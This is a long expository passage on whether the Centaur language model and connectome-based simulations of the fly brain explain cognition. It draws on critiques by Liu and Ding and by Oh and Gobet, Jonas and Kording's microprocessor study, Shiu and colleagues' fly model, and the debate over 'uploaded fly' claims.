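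In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. In the first version they removed the instructions but kept the description of each round. In the second they kept only the keys the person had pressed. In the third they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when only the key presses remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

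The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Even without instructions, a reader who sees that a person pressed J, got nothing and would have earned 50 points by accepting the tree can work out most of the task. The order to answer J is also an odd test of a model meant to predict a person, because the rest of the text shows the person pressing other keys and a good predictor should ignore the order. The version with only key presses is the most damaging to Centaur, since nobody could infer the task from it. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the full text in every comparison, so it was using at least some of what the researchers removed. An outside commentator quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's defenders without refuting the wider programme.

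Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger and more detailed test. They trained their own models on Psych-101, with up to 14 billion parameters, and removed parts of the text in stages for 27 experiments. For each stage they calculated

R = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − score with full text)

where k is the number of possible answers, so that ln k is the score for guessing. If there are two answers, and removing the instructions worsens the score from 0.44 to 0.48, then R is (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or 0.84. The model has kept 84 per cent of its advantage over guessing. The table gives averages over eight models.

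| What the model reads | R |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Also no details of what people saw or the results they got | −0.12 |
| Little except past choices | −0.26 |

In the third row, Oh and Gobet kept the format of every round but replaced the details with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". Replacing the details accounts for 75.7 per cent of the total loss, and removing the instructions for only 12.5 per cent. So they confirm Liu and Ding's result about instructions, but reject the explanation that the models predict from past choices alone. Past choices were enough in the two tasks of this kind that Xie and Zhu had tested, but not in most of the 27.

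A negative R means that the models did worse than guessing. A model that lacked information could still score 0 by giving every option the same probability, so missing information alone cannot explain the result. Oh and Gobet's models had not been trained on texts with the details masked, so part of the drop probably came from the unfamiliar wording. Training a second set of models on masked texts would show how well past choices predict later ones when the format is familiar. Oh and Gobet also did not run the test on Centaur itself, though their models were trained on the same data in much the same way.

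A further test supports their reading. In one experiment, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials did not matter. Shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and the computer set each offer according to the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions in this experiment, as it should. A model that had only learned to copy recent answers would have been sensitive to order in both experiments.

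### Memory for 256 digits

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks basic human limits. Bowers, who also criticised the use of neural networks as models of vision, and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction time. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. The researchers could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, far too fast for a person even to notice a light.

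A defender could reply that a list of 256 digits lies far outside the experiments in Psych-101, just as a mole of gas in 0.1 litre lies outside the range where the ideal gas law works. This reasonably defends Centaur as a tool for ordinary experiments, but it does little to defend the claim that Centaur works in any experiment that can be put into words, since a digit test is easy to put into words. The failure also points to a difference between Centaur's mechanism and human memory. Llama can refer back to every digit in its text, so nothing in its design makes long lists harder to hold in the way they are for people. Centaur can therefore imitate human forgetting only where it has learned from examples of it.

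### Predicting a choice and producing one

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole series of choices. When Centaur predicts the next choice, its input contains the person's actual choices so far, so its earlier mistakes don't carry over. When it simulates a participant, its input contains its own earlier choices instead, so errors can build up.

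A simple model can predict a person's choices well without choosing the way that person does. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and the other does for the next 50. A person who learns from rewards plays the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the remaining 45. A model that always gives a probability of 0.99 to the person's previous choice will be right 98 times out of 99, and its average negative log-likelihood will be about 0.06, which is excellent. But the model doesn't represent rewards, so if it plays by itself, it will switch machines about once in 100 rounds, regardless of how often each one pays out.

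Namazova and colleagues ran this experiment with payout rates of 80 and 20 per cent. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but adapted less well when it played by itself. In some runs it never changed machines after the payouts reversed. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning model rather than from people, so the prediction result is less relevant to the main claim about Centaur. But people usually change machines within several rounds, so the failures to adapt still count against Centaur.

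Their second test was the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and then people get either one or six free choices. With six, they more often try the machine they know less about, because they will have time to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found no such difference in Centaur's own choices, although the task is in Psych-101. Binz and colleagues had used the same task as evidence that Centaur can simulate people. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and sought information about as much as people did. Centaur could earn about as much as people while choosing differently, but the two groups disagree about whether it explores as people do, and neither explains why.

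The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. People sort cards by a rule they have to discover, such as colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting and producing choices. Binz and colleagues suggest that psychologists could try out experiments on simulated people before recruiting real ones, but Centaur would need to do well on new tasks like this one.

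### A model without a stated mechanism

Orr and colleagues argue that better predictions would not bring Centaur closer to being a theory of cognition, because it does not specify any mechanism. They compare it with Soar and ACT-R, two programs developed over decades as general theories of the mind. These programs have specified parts, such as a memory whose contents fade, so they rule out some results. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn to reproduce even that if trained on such data. They also argue that poor predictions would not have refuted any claim about the mind, because the fault could lie in the training data, the training method or the design of the network.

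Binz and colleagues found that, in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64 per cent accuracy but an artificial player's moves with only 35 per cent, although the artificial player had similar statistics. This shows that the finished model learned something specific to people. It does not answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the same method would have produced a model of the artificial player if it had been given that player's data.

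They also point out that Centaur and the people it predicts did not do the same tasks. In one experiment, people watched coloured signals on a screen and had to press a key for one colour but not the other. Centaur was given text stating that a person saw "colour1" and pressed nothing. Nobody has given the written versions to people to check whether they behave the same way. If people behaved differently, Centaur would be accurate about the records of an experiment without simulating anyone who took part in it.

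Other language models may predict choices as well as Centaur without its training. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) let several models look up information about the two-step task while answering. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, with differences that were not always statistically significant. Models without the training could also match brain scans to a similar degree. A difference that is not significant may still be real, and this was only one task. But Binz and colleagues had used that task for both a test of behaviour and their main comparison with the brain, so the result weakens any argument that Centaur succeeds there because its training made it more like a human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues call that inference the ascription fallacy, which in Pylyshyn's terms treats weak equivalence as strong equivalence.

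### Small models, new experiments

Oh and Gobet found that much smaller models do almost as well on familiar experiments, which suggests that Centaur's accuracy there doesn't depend on the vast knowledge in Llama. Training on Psych-101 improved the score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528 (lower is better). A model with 14 billion parameters scored only 0.019 better after training. The 0.6-billion model matched the researchers' own copy of Centaur when its adapters were large enough. With adapters as small as Centaur's, a model needed about 3 billion parameters to match it.

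Model size mattered much more on experiments outside the training data. Oh and Gobet compared eight models whose scores on familiar experiments were all between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 new experiments, the scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Training also helped less on the new experiments. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. A small model can therefore learn the regularities of 160 experiments, but a larger one is needed to apply them to new experiments.

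The new experiments came from Psych-201, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. It contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people, including more children and people from more countries than Psych-101. On tasks that were not in its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the model it was built from, with an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is a small effect by the usual conventions, but it is unlikely to be chance, and a model that had only memorised the 160 experiments it was trained on would not show it. Binz and colleagues also found that each new generation of language models predicts people better before companies train it to be a helpful assistant, and that this training makes the predictions worse.

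Neither collection follows the same person through several experiments. Centaur might therefore predict how people in general do a task without capturing how individuals differ. In tests by Binz and colleagues (2026), adding facts such as age, nationality and education to the text made almost no difference to the models' predictions. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) tests whether a model can predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

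### Two ways to judge a model

In 2001 the American statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures of data analysis. In one, statisticians assume that a particular process generated the data, fit its parameters and interpret them. In the other, analysts treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts held-out data well. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too much on the first approach. He warned that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, which may differ from nature's. He also noted that many models can fit the same data about equally well while giving different accounts of it. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five of 30 possible causes, and several of the best sets may have almost the same error.

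Breiman's warning applies to the models that Centaur beat. A psychologist can fit a simple learning model to someone's choices and estimate a learning rate, which has a clear meaning within the model. But if the person also tends to repeat choices out of habit, and the model has no term for habit, the estimate will be wrong because it partly reflects the habit. When a black box predicts the same choices much better, the simple model may have an omission like this that distorts its estimates.

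The statistician David Cox replied to Breiman that scientists often need predictions for conditions unlike those in their data. One of his examples was the effect on cancer rates of reducing the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. To predict that, an analyst needs some idea of the underlying process. Centaur's memory for 256 digits illustrates his point. A psychologist can see in advance that a theory in which memory has a limited capacity will give a sensible prediction for a list longer than any in the data, but has to test Centaur to find out whether it will.

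The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should not use black boxes for important decisions when a readable model would work as well, which she thinks is often the case. One of her examples is a list of three rules that uses only a defendant's age, sex and number of past offences. It predicts whether the defendant will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system used in American courts. Breiman saw it as a problem that many models can fit the same data equally well, but Rudin thinks this helps, because a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. She also distrusts attempts to explain a black box with a second, simpler model, because the explanation is wrong wherever the two models differ, and if they never differed, the simpler model could replace the black box.

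Rudin is mainly concerned with decisions, and a judge can check three rules without believing they describe why people commit crimes. Psychologists who accept Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement also need the model's parts to correspond to something in the person, and they cannot check this in a black box without first analysing its internal workings. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that neural networks that match human behaviour will have no theoretical value unless researchers can interpret them. This claim is too strong if it covers indirect uses, because a black box can help psychologists improve a theory they already understand.

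### Finding what a theory misses

Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths proposed one such use in 2020 and called it scientific regret minimisation. Psychologists normally improve a theory by examining its largest errors, but many of those are due to chance. Suppose a theory predicts that half of all people will choose option A in a problem, but all three people who were tested on it chose A. The theory may be wrong, but three people choosing at random would all pick A one time in eight. A black box trained on thousands of similar problems gives a better estimate of what a larger group would do. If it predicts that 52 per cent would choose A, the three choices give little reason to change the theory. If it predicts 90 per cent, the theory is probably missing something. The black box estimates the noise ceiling for each problem, and using it this way doesn't require believing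 that people choose by the same mechanism. Oh and Gobet recommend the same role for models like Centaur, but only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

In 2021 Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network on people's choices between gambles in about 13,000 problems. According to Oh and Gobet, the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also arrived independently at the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, a well-known account of choice under risk in which each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. But the value people gave an outcome also depended on the other options in the problem, which prospect theory does not allow for. In a similar 2023 study, Ionatan Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves in a four-in-a-row game and used them to find mistakes in a model of how people plan ahead.

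Very small networks can sometimes be readable themselves. In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on the choices of individual people and animals in reward-learning tasks. Networks with only one to four units often predicted these choices better than the standard learning models. With one unit, the network's whole memory is a single number, so a researcher can graph how that number changes after each combination of choice and reward. These networks are easier to read than Centaur, but each covers only one task. Another method, GeCCo, uses a language model to write specialised models as short programs that people can read. Oh and Gobet report that these programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best models written by hand.

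Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a readable model of how people chose between two products in an experiment. Four experts had rated each product as good or bad, and some experts were more reliable than others. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. One suggestion was that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure that combines fit with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule missed some predictable pattern in the choices.

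They then looked at the ten choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did. In these, people had picked the product that had fewer good ratings but a good rating from a more reliable expert. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a mixture. One part counts all good ratings equally. The other, called take-the-best, gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so that a more reliable expert always outweighs all the less reliable ones together. A number σ between 0 and 1, fitted to each person, sets the share of take-the-best. The new model is easy to understand and scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

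Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. The original rule picks B by two ratings to one. In the mixture, A has a value of 1 and B a value of 2 − 1.25σ, so a person with σ above 0.8 tends to pick A. This accounts for the choices the original rule got wrong.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple rules instead of weighing each expert's rating by its reliability. But the mixture does weigh each rating. Adding its two parts together gives the experts weights of

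1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ

With σ at 0.5, for example, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. A person who trusted the experts to those degrees would make the same choices with the same probabilities. The weighing model that lost the comparison used fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for everybody, so the result is evidence against those weights, not against weighing in general. This is another case of mimicry, here between two readable models. Centaur helped the researchers find a better equation, but no set of choices could show which of the two processes produced them. Records of where people look might distinguish the processes, since someone who follows the best expert can often stop after one pair of ratings, while someone who weighs all four has to read them all. Orr and colleagues complain that the evaluation of Centaur left out this kind of evidence, including eye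 movements and what people say while they work on a problem.

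## A microprocessor and a fly brain: what a complete wiring diagram adds

Psychologists who fit models to people's choices cannot see the cells that produce those choices. Other scientists are building connectomes, which are maps of every nerve cell in a brain and every connection between them, and trying to predict activity and behaviour from them. A connectome can rule out many models that fit the same behaviour, but two cases suggest that it does not explain a system by itself. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring and activity of a computer chip, but could not use standard neuroscience methods to work out how it ran its programs. Yet a very simple simulation built from a fruit fly's wiring correctly predicted most of the cells that make the fly extend its mouthparts.

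### Three video games on a known chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated the MOS 6502 chip as if it were a laboratory animal. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had removed its casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or switches, connect. The team's simulation was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used three of these (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the animal's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

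Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and reads the next one. To add two numbers, it uses circuits called adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording judged every method by whether it led towards this description.

Jonas and Kording first lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. The lesion made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. The transistors perform simple functions such as addition, and a lesion stops a game if the game happens to need that function as it starts. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

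Disabling part of a shop till was informative because the two rival accounts of the till predicted different totals. Jonas and Kording had no rival models of the chip, so disabling its parts could show which ones mattered for a game but not what they did.

Neuroscientists also describe a cell by its tuning curve, a graph of how its firing changes with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors appeared tuned to a particular brightness. None of the five they singled out plays a direct part in setting a pixel's brightness. The apparent tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. If the chip clears its memory while the screen is dark, for example, the transistors that do this will appear tuned to dark pixels.

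The correlations were also misleading about whether transistors work independently. In a set of 64 transistors, large groups switched together far more often than independent transistors would, even though most pairs were almost uncorrelated. Suppose each transistor switches on in 5 per cent of brief time windows, independently of the rest, except that in one window in a thousand all 64 switch on at once. The correlation between any two is only about 0.02, although 64 independent transistors would practically never switch on together. Nerve cells also show weak correlations between pairs and strong coordination in large groups, and researchers often hope to learn from this pattern how the cells interact. It is a poor guide to that, since a chip with very simple interactions produces the same pattern.

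Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, a method that tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects its results. When the chip ran the game Pitfall, the method did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

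Finally, they used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six signals, and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct, and in a brain they would look like a discovery, but they don't show what the chip writes to memory or why.

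### Limits of the methods

Since the 6502 computes, the failure to find its program shows a limit of the methods. A neuroscientist who uses the same methods on a brain and finds no algorithm has little reason to conclude that there isn't one. The rhythms and correlations found in both do not show that the brain works like a chip either, because systems that work in very different ways can produce them.

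A method could fail on a chip and still work on a brain, because the two differ in many ways that Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Brains have hundreds of types of neuron, while the chip has one type of transistor. Neurons behave partly at random, have far more inputs than transistors, and are slower, but many more of them work at once. A small team designed the chip in a few years, while brains evolved. Jonas and Kording answer that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. This is convincing for size and randomness but less so for specialisation. They accept that the parts of a large mammalian brain are much more specialised than those of the chip, and lesions and tuning curves are more informative about a part that always does the same job than about one like an adder, which is used by whatever program is running.

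Better-chosen experiments would also have revealed more. A game uses most of the chip at once. If the chip had repeated a single addition while the experimenters disabled transistors, the lesions that disrupted the addition would have been in the adder and the circuits that supply it. Hodgkin and Huxley did something similar when they held a membrane's voltage constant to separate its currents. Isolating one operation is much harder in a whole animal, since even a simple laboratory task requires attention, perception and movement.

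Jonas and Kording think better theories would have helped most, because someone who knows that chips contain adders can search for one. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, took this approach to the fly's visual system. He predicted from the wiring alone that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and respond to the angle of an edge. Neuroscientists have studied cells that respond to edge angle for decades, so he knew what kind of circuit to look for. He offered the predictions for others to test by recording from the cells.

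### One equation for 127,400 neurons

The chip's wiring was enough for a perfect simulation because engineers also know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Biologists have the fly's wiring but lack this knowledge for most of its neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, filled the gap by assuming that all 127,400 neurons in their model respond in the same simple way. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added up, and fires when the total is high enough:

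dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. The first equation moves v towards V_rest + g with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, so without input the voltage leaks back to rest. The second equation makes the input fade with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse, or point of contact, between the two, rising if the other neuron is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. If v reaches the threshold of −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52 millivolts, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Hodgkin and Huxley derived the impulse from the membrane's currents, whereas here the modeller adds a rule that the neuron fires at the threshold.

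A neuron at rest needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. Solving the equations for inputs that all arrive at the same moment gives a voltage that peaks about 9 milliseconds later:

| Neurons that fire | Rise in voltage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One excitatory neuron with 100 synapses | 4.3 mV | silent |
| Two such neurons | 8.7 mV | fires |
| Two such neurons and an inhibitory one with 50 synapses | 6.5 mV | silent |

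The figure of 0.275 millivolts is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive one motor neuron to about 80 per cent of its maximum. They took the other numbers from earlier studies and from the connectome, which contains about 50 million synapses. To get this far, they made several assumptions that are false or doubtful:

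- All neurons have the same threshold and time constants, and their shapes make no difference.
- There are no neuromodulators or neuropeptides, chemicals that can spread beyond a synapse and change how cells respond.
- There are no gap junctions, which connect cells electrically and do not show up in the images behind the connectome.
- No neuron fires until its inputs make it fire, although many real neurons have baseline activity.
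- Each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory at all its synapses, and software infers which from the images.
- Hunger, thirst and other internal states have no effect.

### Taste and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube through which it feeds. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons on one side, MN9 fired more strongly on the opposite side, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food. MN9's response depended on the fly's particular wiring. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only one of 100 simulations.

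They then used light to activate 106 types of cell in real flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types lifted the proboscis, so predicting "no" for every type would have been right 87 per cent of the time. This makes the ten successes out of 11 more impressive than the overall percentage.

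Their most surprising prediction concerned Ir94e taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction to low salt. In the model, activating these neurons made MN9 fire less. Strongly activating bitter-sensing neurons could silence MN9 even when the sugar signal was strong, but activating the Ir94e neurons could not. Experiments with flies confirmed both points. Activating either group reduced feeding responses to weak sugar water, but only activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to strong sugar water.

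To test the model on a different circuit, Shiu and colleagues simulated the activation of 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, which make a fly groom its antennae when active. The model identified the four types of neuron that earlier experiments had found to be important for this behaviour. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one of these types, with 103 and 78 synapses, but in the model only the first group activated it strongly. Recordings from flies confirmed this prediction, which nobody could have made by counting synapses. In the model, inhibitory cells cancel the second group's effect, but the researchers had not yet tested whether this happens in flies.

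Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent excluding the 106 cell types in the screen. Some of the results were known before Shiu and colleagues built the model, but it has only one free parameter, so they had little opportunity to fit it to those results. Most of the comparisons test only whether a cell is active or whether silencing it matters. The researchers do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

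They also tested some of their assumptions. Making every synapse 30 per cent weaker or stronger reduced the accuracy only to 85 or 88 per cent. They had also assumed that the chemical glutamate always inhibits, although in flies it can also excite. When they assumed instead that it always excites, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and its share of false alarms in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent. The model can therefore idealise the exact strength of a synapse without losing much accuracy in these predictions, but not whether the synapse excites or inhibits.

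Several of the model's errors could be expected from its assumptions. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits another cell that itself inhibits the feeding circuit, so in a real fly, activating Phantom may lift that inhibition. In the model, no cell fires without input, so there is no inhibition to lift. Another cell type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disrupted a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Modellers can learn from such errors because each part of the model, unlike Centaur's parameters, has a stated biological counterpart.

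### Fitting the missing numbers to a task

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections taken from the connectome. Neurons of the same type share the same properties, which leaves 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type responds. The researchers set these numbers without using any recordings of neural activity, by training the network to detect motion in videos. They assumed that detecting motion is what the circuit does.

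They trained 50 copies from different starting points and compared the ten that detected motion best with results from 26 earlier studies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The typical prediction of the ten copies was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The copies also correctly predicted that two families of cells, T4 and T5, detect motion in particular directions.

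Both the wiring and the training contributed to this success. When the unknown numbers were set at random, networks with the full wiring still predicted which cells prefer brightening, but they predicted poorly which direction of motion a cell prefers. Trained networks that included only which cell types connect, without the detailed connections between cells, predicted activity badly.

Even with the same wiring and training, the 50 copies did not all work the same way. A real T4c cell responds to upward motion. It did in some copies, but in others it preferred downward motion, and in the rest it had no preferred direction. The average errors of these three groups on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so performance on the task barely distinguishes the correct mechanism from the reversed one. Recording from one cell type could identify the correct mechanism, because the copies with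 the right direction for T4c also had the right preferences for two of the cell types that supply its input. This is a milder version of the problem with the crab's stomach circuit, in which very different settings produce the same rhythm.

Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that the method works partly because each neuron connects to few others. To test this, they copied only the pattern of connections from artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, trained the copies on the same task, and compared the activity of matching units. When each unit had 10 per cent of the possible connections, the typical correlation was 0.85, but with 80 per cent it was 0.38. When they also copied rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density they tested. A connectome therefore reduces mimicry most when connections are sparse or when the number of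 synapses is a good guide to connection strength.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. They still cannot predict everything the worm does. Shiu and colleagues cite recent recordings in which the connections between worm neurons poorly predicted how activity spreads between them. One reason is that worm neurons also signal through chemicals released outside synapses, and a wiring diagram does not show these signals.

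The fly model's 91 per cent came from an easier test than the worm recordings, so it doesn't mean that biologists understand flies better than worms. Shiu and colleagues tested short routes from a sense organ to a muscle or to a neuron that sends commands to the body, and mostly checked whether a cell was active at all. To match the worm recordings, a model had to predict how signals spread through the whole nervous system. Shiu and colleagues also expect their method to do badly in circuits with extensive signalling outside synapses.

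Researchers can measure the missing influences by activating cells one at a time and recording the effects elsewhere. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes to combine such experiments with the fly's wiring to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the others. The wiring would limit which effects experimenters have to look for.

### Uploaded flies

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's own description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly calls the fly a work in progress and credits existing research, including the model of Lappalainen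 and colleagues. Futurism reported that the underlying brain model had predicted a fly's motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. The same figure appears in the screen of 106 cell types, which measured only one movement of the proboscis.

Neuroscientists quickly objected. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, they asked, among other things, how the brain could control the body when the simulation seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. If engineers design the link between brain and body themselves, a lifelike walk may come more from that link than from the brain.

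Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded to the company with an experiment. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team connected a network based on the worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained it to control the body. The network succeeded, even though worms have no legs. So a trained network's ability to move a fly's body is not evidence that the network works like a fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues had guarded against this kind of error by shuffling the connections and by not training their model to produce the behaviour.

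A new connectome removes one gap by including the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google and others released this map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) present in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Within days, people had posted videos of the simulated nervous system playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these videos and concluded that most do not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one said that the simulation had learned a single music track and made little use of what the fly saw. In others, the programmers had trained an additional network on top of the connectome, and that network could be producing most of the play. Mineault considers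 running a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

Simulations of mice are much further from this goal. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that Eon Systems aims to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, but nobody has yet mapped the wiring of one. Another San Francisco company, Exin, announced a "digital twin" of a living mouse in December 2026. According to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), an AI system chose images and sounds for the mouse over three nights, predicted each response, and corrected its model afterwards. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night. The company's chief executive said that predictions improved every night but that single responses and new kinds of stimulus remained hard to predict. Like Wang and colleagues' model of the mouse's visual cortex, this twin learned from recordings rather than being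 built from wiring. Wang and colleagues published tests on new mice and new kinds of image, whereas the company's account covers only one mouse.

### A simulation of what?

Before any of these fly models existed, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski argued in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (2015) that building a large simulation is not the same as explaining something. He starts from the principle that a mechanism is always a mechanism of some phenomenon, so modellers have to specify what they want to explain before anyone can decide which details belong in the model or whether it is complete. The simulated 6502, for example, contains every transistor and runs every game, but it doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers until somebody asks that question and identifies the few circuits involved.

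Miłkowski's main example was the Blue Brain project, which simulated about 10,000 neurons from the cortex of a two-week-old rat, using data from some 15,000 experiments. The neurons formed a column, which the project's leader, Henry Markram, believed was a unit repeated many times in the cortex. But it was unclear whether such a column has any function of its own. If it doesn't, even a detailed simulation of it has nothing in particular to explain. Miłkowski therefore regarded Blue Brain as an environment for building explanatory models, not as an explanation itself.

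He contrasted it with Spaun, a simulation by Chris Eliasmith's laboratory that has 2.5 million much simpler neurons. Spaun can do eight tasks, such as copying a handwritten digit or recalling a list, and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It is meant to explain how a brain switches flexibly between tasks, but Miłkowski thinks even this goal is not specific enough. People find it hard to return to a task they have just had to suppress, and Spaun does not reproduce this. That counts as a failure only if "switching flexibly" was supposed to include such difficulties.

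By this standard, Shiu and colleagues asked a good question: which cells make a fly extend its proboscis when it tastes sugar? Experimenters can check the answer cell by cell. The question also justifies some of the omissions. A model of that reflex can leave out the cells for flight, but it has to include neuropeptides if Usnea uses them to control feeding. "Uploading a fly" doesn't specify a phenomenon, so it doesn't settle what a simulation may leave out or what would count as failure. Miłkowski adds that modellers usually have to insert parts without evidence to make a program run, so a working simulation is not necessarily a complete explanation.

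Large simulations can be useful without explaining anything themselves. *Learning from large scale neural simulations* distinguishes using them to develop hypotheses from using them to collect data that is hard to get otherwise. A 2013 Blue Brain study by Michael Reimann and colleagues did both. Electrodes in the brain pick up slow voltage changes called local field potentials, which researchers had traditionally attributed to currents at synapses and the passive currents that balance them. Nobody can measure the currents of thousands of cells at once, so the team simulated them and calculated the voltage an electrode would record. They found that currents through the cells' active channels contributed most. They also predicted that the cells' spikes would heavily contaminate the signal at around 150 cycles per second, a prediction that another group had confirmed by the time Miłkowski wrote.

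## The free energy principle and the charge of confusing map with territory

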